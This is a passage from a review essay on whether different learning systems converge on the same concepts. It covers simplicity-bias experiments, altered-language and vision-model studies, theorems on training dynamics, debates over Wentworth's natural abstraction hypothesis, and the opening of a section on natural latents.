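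On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. Both did badly on very complicated targets. A learner with no bias did no better than chance on any target. This is the same interaction as in the row of labels, with accuracy as the outcome. The strongly biased networks usually learned a rule simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complicated rule.

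An explicit limit on complexity can partly substitute for a bias. The researchers also discarded every rule above a chosen complexity and trained on 100 examples. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the examples. They did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's errors grew in proportion, while those of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed. The bias therefore worked about as well as knowing the target's complexity in advance.

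Two learners that each get a fraction *e* of yes-or-no questions wrong must agree on at least 1 − 2*e* of them, since they can differ only where one of them is wrong, so two networks with 5% errors agree on at least 90% of cases. Strongly biased networks therefore make similar predictions on simple targets, but this is no longer guaranteed when the bias is weaker or the target is more complex. The networks had, however, seen many of the same examples, because two random sets of 64 combinations out of 128 share half their members on average. The study also did not compare the networks' internal variables.

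Changing σ could affect more than the bias, since networks with large initial weights are often hard to train. This objection is weaker than it might seem, because the researchers compared networks only once they had fitted every training example, and the formula's predictions came from untrained networks. But the networks were tiny, and a bias measured before training may matter less in large models. Mingard and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the recent progress in language models comes from biases that the training procedure introduces.

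### Random labels and altered languages

A simpler kind of experiment keeps the learner the same and removes structure from the world. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels on a standard set of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks learned every training label but did no better than chance on new photographs. So their bias towards simple rules does not stop them memorising labels that have no structure.

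Mingard and colleagues tested intermediate cases by training networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with none, 25% or 50% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. With clean labels, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias did significantly better on new digits, and the advantage shrank as the share of wrong labels grew. Varying the structure by degrees makes it easier to see that the value of a bias depends on the data.

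Experiments can also vary the structure of language data. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) altered English text to create languages that no human community would speak, for example by shuffling the words, reversing their order, or placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. They trained a separate network with GPT-2's architecture on each language and reported that the networks had more trouble with the impossible languages than with English. Because only the data varied, the experiment tests whether the same learner would do as well in a world without the grammar of a human language.

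Only some of the alterations remove structure. Random shuffling destroys the information in the word order, so every learner should find the text harder to predict. Reversing each sentence loses no information, because reversing it again restores the original, and a short program that predicts one version needs only a few extra instructions to predict the other. So if a network learns the reversed language more slowly, the cause is a bias in the network that suits text in one direction. An experiment that calls both kinds of alteration "impossible" mixes a change in the world's structure with a change in how well that structure suits the learner.

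Tim Hunter (2025) identified a confound in the most important comparison, which was supposed to show that the networks resist rules based on counting words. Rules in human grammar refer to constituents, which are groups of words that act as a unit, such as "the old man". Kallini and colleagues never compared a counting rule with a rule based on constituents, so the counting rule might be harder for some other reason. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied the same method to more languages and more alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily, and no measure of its learning separated the human languages as a group from the altered ones. The original result therefore holds for some alterations of English, but it is not good evidence that GPT-2 shares the biases of human children.

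### Different designs and the same pictures

Studies of vision models usually keep the pictures the same and change the learner. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 models with recordings of human brain activity. In sets of models chosen to differ mainly in one respect, those with different architectures or training objectives predicted the recordings about equally well. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

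If models with different designs match the brain equally well, design does not seem to matter much for this kind of conceptual convergence. But two models can match the brain equally well in different ways and still not match each other. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with one another as well as with brains. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in the internal vectors of networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a shared set that all these networks use for natural images. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its resemblance to the brain, which is strong evidence that the match does not depend on features peculiar to one network. But these dimensions are a small part of what a network represents, and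 the rest may differ from network to network.

The training images matter, but this does not settle whether the world or the learner is responsible. A set of photographs, like a body of text, reflects human choices as well as the world, so changing the set changes both influences.

#### World models with different eyes

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will change after an action. Theirs had an encoder that turns each picture into vectors and a predictor that uses past vectors and actions to predict the next picture's vectors. They trained a predictor on each of several frozen encoders, keeping the predictor's design, the form of its objective and the five simulated tasks the same.

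Six of the seven encoders were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Four of these were DINOv2 models of different sizes, trained on pictures without labels. The other two were SigLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, and MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The seventh encoder was a ResNet, a convolutional network. The researchers used the predictor with the smallest DINOv2, after ten rounds of training, as a reference and measured how closely the other predictors matched it on which states of the environment are near neighbours.

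The predictors with SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference as they trained, while the predictor with the ResNet stayed near its low starting level. Training on prediction seems to have produced some new agreement beyond the similarity the encoders already had. Agreement was usually lower for the predictors after one round of training than for the encoders, and then often rose by the tenth round, although the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders. In longer runs of up to 50 rounds, agreement did not rise steadily, though the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

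Li and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly limits convergence, but the models' planning scores suggest another possibility. Three of the tasks measure success rate, and the other two measure distance from the goal, where lower is better.

| Encoder | PointMaze | PushT | Wall | Rope (distance) | Granular (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 100% | 90% | 90% | 1.24 | 0.50 |
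| SigLIP | 100% | 68% | 86% | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| MAE | 88% | 72% | 56% | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 76% | 26% | 30% | 1.73 | 0.85 |

The ResNet model did worst of the seven in every task except PointMaze. Its predictor might differ from the others because convolution leads to different concepts, or because this ResNet supplied poorer information and the model never learned the tasks well. Huh and colleagues propose that weak models differ from strong ones whatever their design. If so, the ResNet result is little evidence about the effect of architecture. Testing a convolutional encoder that matched DINOv2 at planning would help separate the two explanations. Every predictor was a transformer, so the study varied what the learners saw more than how they learned. Each predictor also learned to predict its own encoder's vectors, so the targets differed even though the objective had the same form.

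Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' parts were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small connecting pieces. In PointMaze, the combinations succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In Wall, combining DINOv2 and SigLIP gave a success rate of 62% or 64%, depending on which came first, compared with 90% and 86% for the whole models. When MAE supplied the first half, the rate in Wall fell to 2% with DINOv2 and to zero with SigLIP. They attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in that task. But MAE alone succeeded more than half the time, so agreement about near neighbours was not enough to make the parts interchangeable.

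Mathematical work on world models supports the idea that learners with similar predictions have similar structure only if they meet certain conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies machines with hidden states that receive an action and produce an output at each step. One machine has two states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for as long as it receives the action "continue", while the action "stay" freezes it for a step. Another machine behaves identically but has four states, and merging them in pairs turns it into the first. For some patterns of behaviour no such common simplification exists, even approximately, so two machines can behave identically and have quite different states. Cifuentes proves that, under some conditions, one does exist for machines whose states are vectors that change linearly and for machines in which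 the last state, action and output together determine the next state. In the linear case, the smallest machines for two similar behaviours have similar structure, and the possible difference in structure shrinks in proportion to the difference in behaviour.

### Agreement among networks that people do not share

Most comparisons use ordinary pictures, on which a good network and a person usually give the same answer. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it, for instance by calling a dog a car. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that agreement on most pictures is different from agreement on all of them, which can be tested only by searching for disagreements. They also note that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others, even those with different architectures,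 but does not fool people to a comparable degree.

The networks here agree with one another but not with people, although networks and people classify the same dogs and cars. World structure alone cannot explain this, because the networks agree on a mistake. They must share something that people lack, which might be a bias or their training on similar collections of still photographs.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan kept the same pictures and labels but changed how a network processes the pictures. A person looks at an object through a stream of slightly different images, because the eyes are always moving and the view is sharp only near the centre. They imitated this by giving the network each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. They also combined the predictions of several layers in a way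 that prevents any single layer from dominating.

In the paper's own tests with a standard set of attacks, the network correctly classified 72% of altered pictures from a set with ten classes and 48% from a set with a hundred, without any training on altered pictures. Changes chosen to make the network assign a picture to a different class often looked to people like features of that class. The network's errors had become more like human errors, which suggests that the way a learner samples the world affects which concepts it shares with others.

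The accuracy figures have not held up well. Other researchers studied this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) and found it far weaker against attacks designed for it. Much of the network's disagreement with people remained, but the standard attacks had missed it. The interpretable changes are still suggestive, but they don't show that the network draws the boundary between classes where people do.

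### Tasks where simplicity is a handicap

Networks may converge because they all prefer simple rules. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) tested whether this preference is always useful. For each task, they kept the rest of the network the same and searched for the activation function that gave the best results. This function is the part of each unit that *Neural Redshift* had found to control the bias. On images, the best functions were nearly identical to the common ones. On tables of records, tasks with numerical answers, and some algorithmic tasks, functions that favoured more complicated rules did better.

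A bias that suits pictures is therefore not the best one for every kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues found that a network designed for photographs also predicted well on tables, but a bias can be good enough for a task without being the best for it. If engineers designed each network for its task, networks for tables might come to have different biases from networks for pictures.

Simplicity can also lead learners to the same wrong concept. A shortcut is a superficial feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, if every photographed cow is in a field, a learner might identify cows by the grass. Teney and colleagues found that less simple rules helped here too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades probably relies on a shortcut. It proposes using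 a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts, because whatever such a network can learn easily may be one. Two networks that share a strong simplicity bias may both learn to identify cows by the grass, and they would agree and appear correct when tested on more photographs from the same fields.

### What the training procedure selects

Many solutions are often equally good for a given network design and dataset, and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, isolate this effect in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but infinitely many combinations of layers produce the same result.

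Suppose the network has to reproduce two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One network passes both through its hidden layer unchanged. Another multiplies *x*₁ by 10 and *x*₂ by 0.1 in the first layer and undoes this scaling in the second. Their predictions are identical, so they fit any data equally well. But in the second network's hidden layer, two inputs look similar if they have similar values of *x*₁, almost regardless of *x*₂. Only a vanishingly small share of the networks that fit equally well have matching hidden layers.

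SGD does not treat the two networks alike. Because it moves in steps of a certain size η and learns from a few random examples at a time, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

average error + η × average squared size of the gradient,

where the gradient is the direction and size of the change in the weights that an example calls for. If the inputs and the noise in the labels have the same variance in each direction, the second term in this example is proportional to the sum of the squares of the four multipliers. It is 4 for the network that changes nothing and about 200 for the other, so SGD prefers the first. Without any noise in the labels, both networks would fit every example exactly and the gradient would be zero for both, which would remove the preference.

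The theorem states that if two of these networks both reach the minimum of this combined quantity, all their hidden layers match, up to rotation and overall scale. The networks may have different depths and widths, and each may sit between other layers that stay fixed during training. The proof makes strong assumptions about the data:

- The right answers are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise.
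- The noise does not depend on the input and varies in every direction of the output.
- The two networks see the same examples in different forms, and an invertible linear transformation turns one form into the other.

Under the third assumption, "different data" are different views of the same things, with no information lost. Ziyin and Chuang note that models trained on completely unrelated data do not match. The theorem also does not hold for labels in general, because a network's errors usually depend on the input, which violates the second assumption. Finally, the theorem treats the step size as vanishingly small and describes the minimum of the approximate quantity without proving that SGD reaches it.

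Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers usually add during training, can also break the match. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, proves that weight decay leads to representations that do not match. In the two-number example, suppose a second network receives *x*₁ already multiplied by ten. Under the gradient term, its hidden layer still gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ equal weight, like the first network's. Under weight decay alone, the hidden layer gives *x*₁ about three times the weight of *x*₂, because the penalty does not depend on the scale of the inputs.

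Ziyin and Chuang conclude that the match in this model comes entirely from the training procedure, and not from any of the causes Huh and colleagues proposed (many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simple functions). The training procedure is therefore itself an inductive bias. The data still matter, because both networks have to learn the same linear function.

The result seems to conflict with the evidence from Mingard and colleagues, whose formula predicted the outcome without reference to SGD. However, they measured which rule a network computes, while the theorem is about which internal variables it uses to compute a given rule. The design and the data may mostly determine a network's predictions, while the training procedure has a larger effect on its concepts. This is only a guess, because the two settings are so different. Training can also affect which rule a network learns,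 and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, finds that networks learn simpler, more structured mappings faster.

The freedom to rotate also limits what we can conclude about concepts from the theorem. The training procedure determines how similar a layer's representations of any two inputs are, but one layer may represent the disc's position and size separately while another with the same similarities mixes them.

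### The missing experiment

A test of the two explanations needs to use learners with different biases, train them on disjoint samples, and vary the structure of their world by degrees. None of these studies does all three. Mingard and colleagues varied bias and structure, but their networks learned from overlapping examples. Li and colleagues used the same simulated tasks for all their models, and the experiments on language mostly used one type of network.

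Learners that share examples can agree without structure in the world or a suitable bias, and scarce data can hide agreement that would otherwise appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* separates the influences on agreement into signal, bias and noise, where the signal is the set of attributes each object has and the noise comes from limited data. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors, agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement due to noise appears to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. Frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways, and only an experiment that varies the number of examples of the same word could isolate the effect of frequency. Subtracting each model's average vector also consistently increased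 agreement, which suggests that some of the difference between models is an offset that can be removed.

Similarity scores also need to be corrected for chance, so Gröger and colleagues compared each score with scores obtained after shuffling which picture goes with which caption. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by overall layout, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by agreement about nearest neighbours.

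Experiments could start with the small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which take little compute to train. One network could train on 40 of the 128 input combinations and another on 40 different ones, leaving 48 that neither has seen. The target rule would range from very simple to random in perhaps ten steps. Each network could have any of several values of σ, so that some pairs would share a bias and others would not. In a control group, both networks in a pair would train on the same 40 combinations. Agreement on the unseen 48 would need a correction for chance, because simple rules often give the same answer nearly everywhere. Two unrelated networks that each answer "no" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance.

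To study concepts as well as predictions, the researchers would compare the hidden layers of pairs of networks that made the same predictions, with and without weight decay. The hidden layers would need more than seven inputs to be informative, and the networks would have to differ in more than σ, for example in their activation functions. But the set-up has an advantage over photographs and text, because its data haven't been filtered through human perception.

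The experiment would produce a table of agreement for each combination of target and pair of biases. If learners with very different biases agreed about simple targets after seeing different examples, the structure of the world would be enough to make that range of learners converge. If agreement disappeared as soon as the biases differed, even for the simplest targets, the similarity of the learners would explain much more of the agreement between current networks. More likely, agreement would fail at some intermediate difference in bias, and that difference would be larger for simpler targets.

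## For which learners an abstraction is natural

If learners that differ enough don't form the same concepts, anyone who calls an abstraction natural has to say for which learners. Wentworth's phrase "wide variety of cognitive architectures" doesn't specify this, and much of the debate about his hypothesis is over which learners it should cover. The debate is about whether learners form the same concepts, since all of them may predict equally well.

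### Four conditions

*Abstractions are not Natural* considers possible counterexamples to the natural abstraction hypothesis and how a defender would explain them. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first forms the concept "blue". A defender would attribute this to the cameras. Someone who has never come across a computer has no concept of a laptop, which a defender would attribute to the environment. A tarantula would not learn the concept "Bulgaria" from any number of lectures on Bulgarian history, which a defender would attribute to its nervous system. With these conditions added, the hypothesis covers only learners with similar sensors, environments and constraints.

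The author uses a game to introduce similar goals as a further factor. The board has 6 by 6 cells, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one cell at a time and can flip the cell under it. After a million steps, the player gets its score and the board resets to a random pattern. System A earns a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. System B earns a point for every white cell on the outer rim and every black cell in the inner 4-by-4 square.

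Either system could play perfectly with no abstraction, using a table that lists the right colour for each of the 36 cells. If training penalises long programs, the author expects A to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "middle square". Nobody trained these systems, but the prediction is plausible because each pair of categories is useless for the other goal. The rim has 20 cells, 10 of them in the top half, and the middle square has 16, 8 of them in the top half. If B could distinguish only the two halves, its best policy would be to paint everything white and score 20 out of 36, which it could do without any categories. If A could distinguish only rim from middle, it would score 18, no better than if it ignored position.

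The author says that with all four conditions in place, the hypothesis comes dangerously close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. The author also offers to change one of the conditions to design a system that lacks any given supposedly natural abstraction.

Even if that offer succeeded every time, it would not refute the hypothesis that some abstractions are common to a wide range of learners. It would show only that each abstraction is missing from some learner. For example, a tarantula's inability to count would not make numbers peculiar to humans. The charge that the hypothesis is trivial therefore depends on how similar learners must be to share abstractions. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the author prompted the post, suggested a way to measure this. Perhaps a small change in a system's goals changes its abstractions only slightly, and a large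 change in abstractions requires exponentially different goals. The game does not support this, because two goals that are equally easy to state lead to unrelated categories.

### Replies from defenders

One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* accepts only the condition about environments. In the commenter's view, similar sensors help weak learners, but capable ones can do without them. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The commenter also says that the hypothesis would be false if systems with different constraints and goals failed to converge, provided that the goals reward general-purpose ability and the systems attain it.

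In this reply, the commenter names a class of learners that is far from trivial, and also covers narrower agents in a weaker sense. Wentworth's hypothesis already requires natural abstractions to form a discrete set, and the commenter adds that a narrow agent uses a subset of these abstractions. Agents with similar sensors or goals use more similar subsets.

On this account, A and B are narrow agents with different subsets of the list of abstractions. That works only if "top half" and "outer rim" are both on the list, and nothing about the board explains why they would be. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 cells into two groups, and one could write a scoring rule that makes any of them the useful one. Only the cursor's moves connect the cells, whereas the particles of a gas collide and exchange energy, so the game is a poor test of a hypothesis about structured worlds. It does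 show that any discreteness has to come from the structure of the environment, because the learners' goals do not supply it.

When asked whether unnatural abstractions are impossible, the same commenter said that they only require more computation or data. A system could simulate everything at the quantum level or learn from exponentially more data, but correct reasoning that uses little of either relies on the natural abstractions. These save little on the small board, but on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the table would need a million entries, while "top half" would need only the number of the middle row, which takes about ten bits. So this argument is stronger for larger worlds. It rules out the table but doesn't favor either halves or rim, because both have short descriptions.

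Another commenter challenges the condition about goals by putting both systems on the same board. A and B want the same colour in 18 cells and opposite colours in the other 18. A must distinguish the rim from the middle to predict which of its cells B will flip back, so a capable A would learn B's categories even though they are not part of its own goal. The commenter concludes that what is natural depends on what counts as part of nature. None of the four categories is natural if nature is the board alone, but if it includes the players or their scoring rules, each category becomes natural when a player who needs it joins the game.

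This is a sound counterexample to the claim that only systems with similar goals share abstractions. The convergence is local, though, because A learns "outer rim" as a fact about B, and a different opponent would make a different category worth learning. The commenter treats honeybee dances the same way. Bees switch to a different dance when food is beyond a certain distance, and that threshold may matter only to bees and the people who study them, while distance itself matters far more widely. The post had already pointed out that people who cared a great deal about the dances still needed years to understand them.

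Another comment notes that deaf-blind people such as Helen Keller acquire the same concepts as everyone else through touch. This is good evidence that learners can form the same concepts without particular senses, but weaker evidence that the structure of the world explains why, because Keller learned a language from people who already had those concepts.

### The pressure of a gas

The pixel game supports the sceptic's view because its world has so little structure. A gas is a harder case for the sceptic, since its pressure seems useful to know whatever one's goals are. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto raised the doubt with Wentworth, arguing that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, but that a mind that cared about the position of one particular particle would not find it useful.

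Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary for that mind. As with his box of balls, they soon contain all the information from an earlier measurement that helps predict where the particle will be. Soto objected that pressure and position divide the possible states of the gas in independent ways, so knowing the pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that an agent does not choose which states it tracks. Its observations determine which states it can tell apart, and its goals determine only what it discards from those observations. If no feasible measurement could predict some fine detail of the position, the best summary for that detail is empty, and the agent has no use for any abstraction.

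The argument depends on observers having limited precision, but that precision can vary widely. Even if an error only doubled at each collision, an instrument a thousand times as precise could track a molecule for just ten more collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Pressure is therefore natural for a very wide range of observers, except those with almost perfect measurements and those who care only about the next few collisions.

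Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because observers with different sensors would pick out different states and might need different summaries. Wentworth agreed. Soto then asked why this did not threaten the plan of finding human concepts inside an AI system, since such a system might develop a goal about some molecular pattern and reshape its abstractions to fit that goal.

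In reply, Wentworth described a game whose players do not learn how to win until late. Until then, their best strategy is to collect resources, information and all-purpose tools, and to be ready to learn new abstractions quickly. Goals of this kind reward general intelligence. He claims that people have it, in the sense that they could learn almost any natural abstraction when they needed to, though there are many they do not track. He expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be dangerous. Soto restated the idea with the example of a thermal camera. An agent whose eyes cannot detect infrared builds an instrument that can, and as two agents keep extending their senses in this way, their initial differences matter less and less. Soto thought the idea reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

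The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because two agents could both be able to learn every abstraction on Wentworth's list and still use entirely different ones at any given moment.

Soto considered removing the observer from the definition by counting a summary as natural if it served most observers and goals well on average. He expected the right average to be hard to choose. An average needs weights, and nothing in the problem determines them, which is also why Müller's search for a natural universal machine failed. If observers' abstractions differ widely, the average will also describe few of them.

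Another participant objected that the world limits which abstractions are natural more than this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of the point in America that has half the population on either side of it. Anyone could define this summary but hardly anyone would want it, whereas almost any mind that modelled gases would arrive at pressure. Soto answered that such judgements are circular, because a summary is useful for predicting or controlling something, so whoever calls it useful has already decided what matters.

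### When all goals prefer the same information

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical post and not the review of nearly the same name, makes the circularity exact. An agent meets the world in some state *x*. An encoder *φ* reduces the state to one of a limited number of messages, and the agent chooses an action from the message alone. If the encoder is deterministic, it divides the states into groups, one for each message, and these groups are the agent's abstractions. For a goal *U*, the value of the encoder is what the agent can achieve by the best use of it:

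value of *φ* for *U* = the maximum, over all policies *π*, of the average of *U*(*x*, *π*(*φ*(*x*))).

David Blackwell worked out when one encoder is at least as good as another for every goal. For deterministic encoders, this holds exactly when every group of the first lies inside a group of the second. The condition is sufficient because an agent with the finer groups can always merge them. To see that it is necessary, suppose the first encoder puts states *x* and *y* in one group and the second separates them. An agent with the second encoder can then get twice as much reward from a goal that rewards one action in *x*, a different action in *y*, and nothing else.

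So when two encoders have the same number of groups but divide the states differently, neither is better for every goal. Averaging over goals does not settle which is better. If the weights on goals treat all states alike, any two encoders with the same group sizes have the same average value. On the pixel board, the top half, the dark squares of a chessboard pattern, and a set of 18 cells chosen at random all have the same size, so they are equally useful on average under such weights. This no-free-lunch result for abstractions confirms that Soto's average would depend entirely on the weights.

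Different agents form the same concepts when the world limits what their goals can be about. If all their goals concern one system, which they observe indirectly, the smallest encoder that serves every such goal treats two observations as the same exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the system. Wentworth proved an earlier version of this result, and his answer about the gas has the same form, with the later state of the gas as the system. Agents that cannot make all these distinctions may still disagree about which to keep.

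A stronger restriction is a common world, in which the state and the action together determine the outcome and goals concern only outcomes. All goals can then agree on how to group states, even when the agents are very limited. In one of the post's examples, the state has two independent features, which can be pictured as four colours and five shapes. To get the outcome it wants, an agent chooses a key that fits either the colour or the shape, and the wrong key yields nothing. A matching shape key always works, but a matching colour key fails 1% of the time. An agent that can distinguish only four groups should sort by colour, which succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 80% for sorting by shape. An agent that can distinguish five groups should sort by shape, which always succeeds.

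Agents with the same capacity therefore have the same abstraction, whatever their goals. But the four-group and five-group abstractions have nothing in common, because colour carries no information about shape. In a second example, all goals lead to the same encoder with four groups, to different encoders with five to thirteen, and to the same encoder again with fourteen. The larger encoders in this example subdivide the original four groups, so the first abstraction is preserved as capacity grows.

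The author built both worlds to behave this way and does not claim that real ones do. The model counts only messages, not computation, and assumes that every agent makes the best use of what it knows. *Natural Abstraction* also discusses Wentworth's example of DNA, which weakens the conclusion about capacity. A person can know that a tree species' DNA accounts for what its trees have in common without knowing the sequence. If a capable agent can refer to an abstraction without storing it, agents of different capacity may differ less than the agents with the keys do.

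### Scale and shared pressures

In an April 2026 essay, a writer trained in theoretical physics and its philosophy argues that the real world does not single out one set of abstractions either. Her main example is also the gas. To count the microscopic states a gas could be in, we have to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and the entropy depends on the size we choose, which is arbitrary. Temperature is the average energy of motion in a thin gas but something different in radiation, so it does not correspond to any single microscopic property.

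Neither point is a strong objection. Changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of the gas, so it doesn't change the entropy differences that experiments measure. Gases and radiation are made of different things but both have a temperature, and this could equally be evidence that temperature is a feature of the world.

Her argument from scale is stronger. Light behaves like a bundle of rays when its wavelength is tiny compared with the objects around it. But at a caustic, such as the bright curve of light inside a cup, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need concepts that belong to neither rays nor everyday optics. She holds that theories for different scales often join abruptly like this, so learners trained at different scales might form abstractions that don't fit together. Today's networks provide no evidence against this, since they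 all learn from human-made data. A defender of convergence could reply that it will appear once a system learns from data at every scale. She answers that such data would still come from human instruments.

One commenter thought she gave shared data too much credit, and reported results from a network trained on which items occur near each other in time. Shuffling the order removed 95% of the signal, and the same kind of signal worked on measurements of gene activity. These figures come from one person's comment, but they suggest that structure in time is a constraint that does not come from human habits of description. It is also unclear how far the essay's argument applies beyond narrow learners. Physicists use both rays and waves, so a general learner can have two theories even when the join between them is abrupt.

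The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape because fast swimming requires it. The shape also depends on having a spine. Squid have none, and they hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The hypothesis predicts that learners will likewise form similar abstractions when their environments and the pressures on them are similar. The most general pressure is to compress information. Describing an apple atom by atom would take some 10^25 numbers, but its position and momentum are often enough.

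On this view, aliens subject to the same physics should discover arithmetic, geometry and lasting objects. If they also live at about the human scale, they should have categories like solids, containers, paths and tools. They should arrive at the concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they study human life or learn from human data. A learner's architecture can matter as much as its environment. The hypothesis's example is a vision network that made more human-like errors once it processed each picture at several resolutions.

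The learner-bias explanation and the natural abstraction hypothesis make different predictions when the pressures on learners change and the world stays the same. Only the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that learners should still agree. Some readers doubted that the two differ, because convergence and the constraint behind it seem to be the same fact. Wings, for example, evolved repeatedly because the laws of physics limit how anything can fly. Most existing evidence cannot decide between the hypotheses, because it comes from similar learners.

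Another reader attributed the difference to the choice of axes. Colours that are close together when measured by red, green and blue may be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural clusters therefore need a natural set of axes, while the convergent abstraction hypothesis needs only learners that happen to use similar ones. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory does not depend on axes. If one draws points from two bell curves and then smoothly warps the plane, the clusters may no longer be visible, but the shortest description of the points still includes two sources. That is a fair answer about the data, but whether a given learner would find the two sources depends on its bias, as it did for the disc's position and size.

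### A relative definition

These disputes are easier to follow if "natural" is defined relative to a world, a class of learners and a resource limit. An abstraction is then natural if every learner in the class that achieves its own goal as well as the limit allows in that world uses the abstraction or one that translates into it. The world includes any other agents in it. The learner class specifies sensors, biases and goals, and the resource limit covers memory, computation and data. The definition also has to state which translations are allowed, as does any claim that learners converge on the same concepts.

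In the pixel game, whether a category is natural depends on how the definition's blanks are filled. "Top half" is natural for the class that contains only A if the limit excludes the table of 36 cells. If the limit allows the table, A can play perfectly without the category, so it is not natural. For the class that contains A and B, neither pair of categories is natural when they play on separate boards. Both pairs may be natural when A and B share a board and predict each other well enough.

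Enlarging the learner class can remove natural abstractions but never add them, because every learner in the class has to use an abstraction for it to count as natural. Raising the cost limit can both remove and add them. In the world of colours and shapes, for example, moving from four groups to five removes one natural abstraction and adds an unrelated one.

| Position | World | Learner class | Cost limit |
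|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstractions are not Natural* | Similar environments | Similar sensors and goals | Similar pressure for short programs |
| Reply from general ability | Mostly the same environment | Any sensors and goals that allow general-purpose ability | No exponentially large computation or data |
| Reply from the shared board | The board and its players | Players able to predict one another | Enough to learn the other's categories |
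| Wentworth on the gas | A gas after many collisions | Any goals, imprecise sensors | No near-perfect measurement |
| Essay on scale | One range of physical scale | Similar biases and human-made data | Not stated |
| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | Similar environments | Similar pressures, sometimes similar architecture | Tight enough to reward compression |
| *Natural Abstraction*, common world | Fixed links from actions to outcomes | All goals, with the best use of information | A fixed number of groups |

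The word "uses" in the definition matters as much as the three blanks. If it were replaced with "could learn", Wentworth's general agents would share almost every abstraction, including honeybee dances. *Abstractions are not Natural* would treat this as a different hypothesis, because it no longer implies that learners converge without trying to. Changing "every learner" to "almost every learner" would be closer to what most defenders intend, but someone would then have to choose the weights that Soto's average lacked.

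## What the natural latent theorems guarantee, and for which learners

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) prove a form of conceptual convergence for one class of learners. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They work out when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable contains all the information in hers, whichever one he uses. Hers has to be a natural latent, which means that it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

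### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the agents observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each could be a single bit or a long list of measurements. A latent variable Λ mediates between them if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help predict the later ones only because they reveal the bias. The bias therefore mediates between the early and late rolls.

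A latent variable is redundant if either observable alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) with probability 1,

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it.

A latent can easily satisfy one condition without the other. *X*₁ is itself a mediator, because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant, because it can be stated without looking at either observable. A mediator must contain enough information to explain the connection between the observables, and a redundant latent can't contain anything that only one of them reveals.

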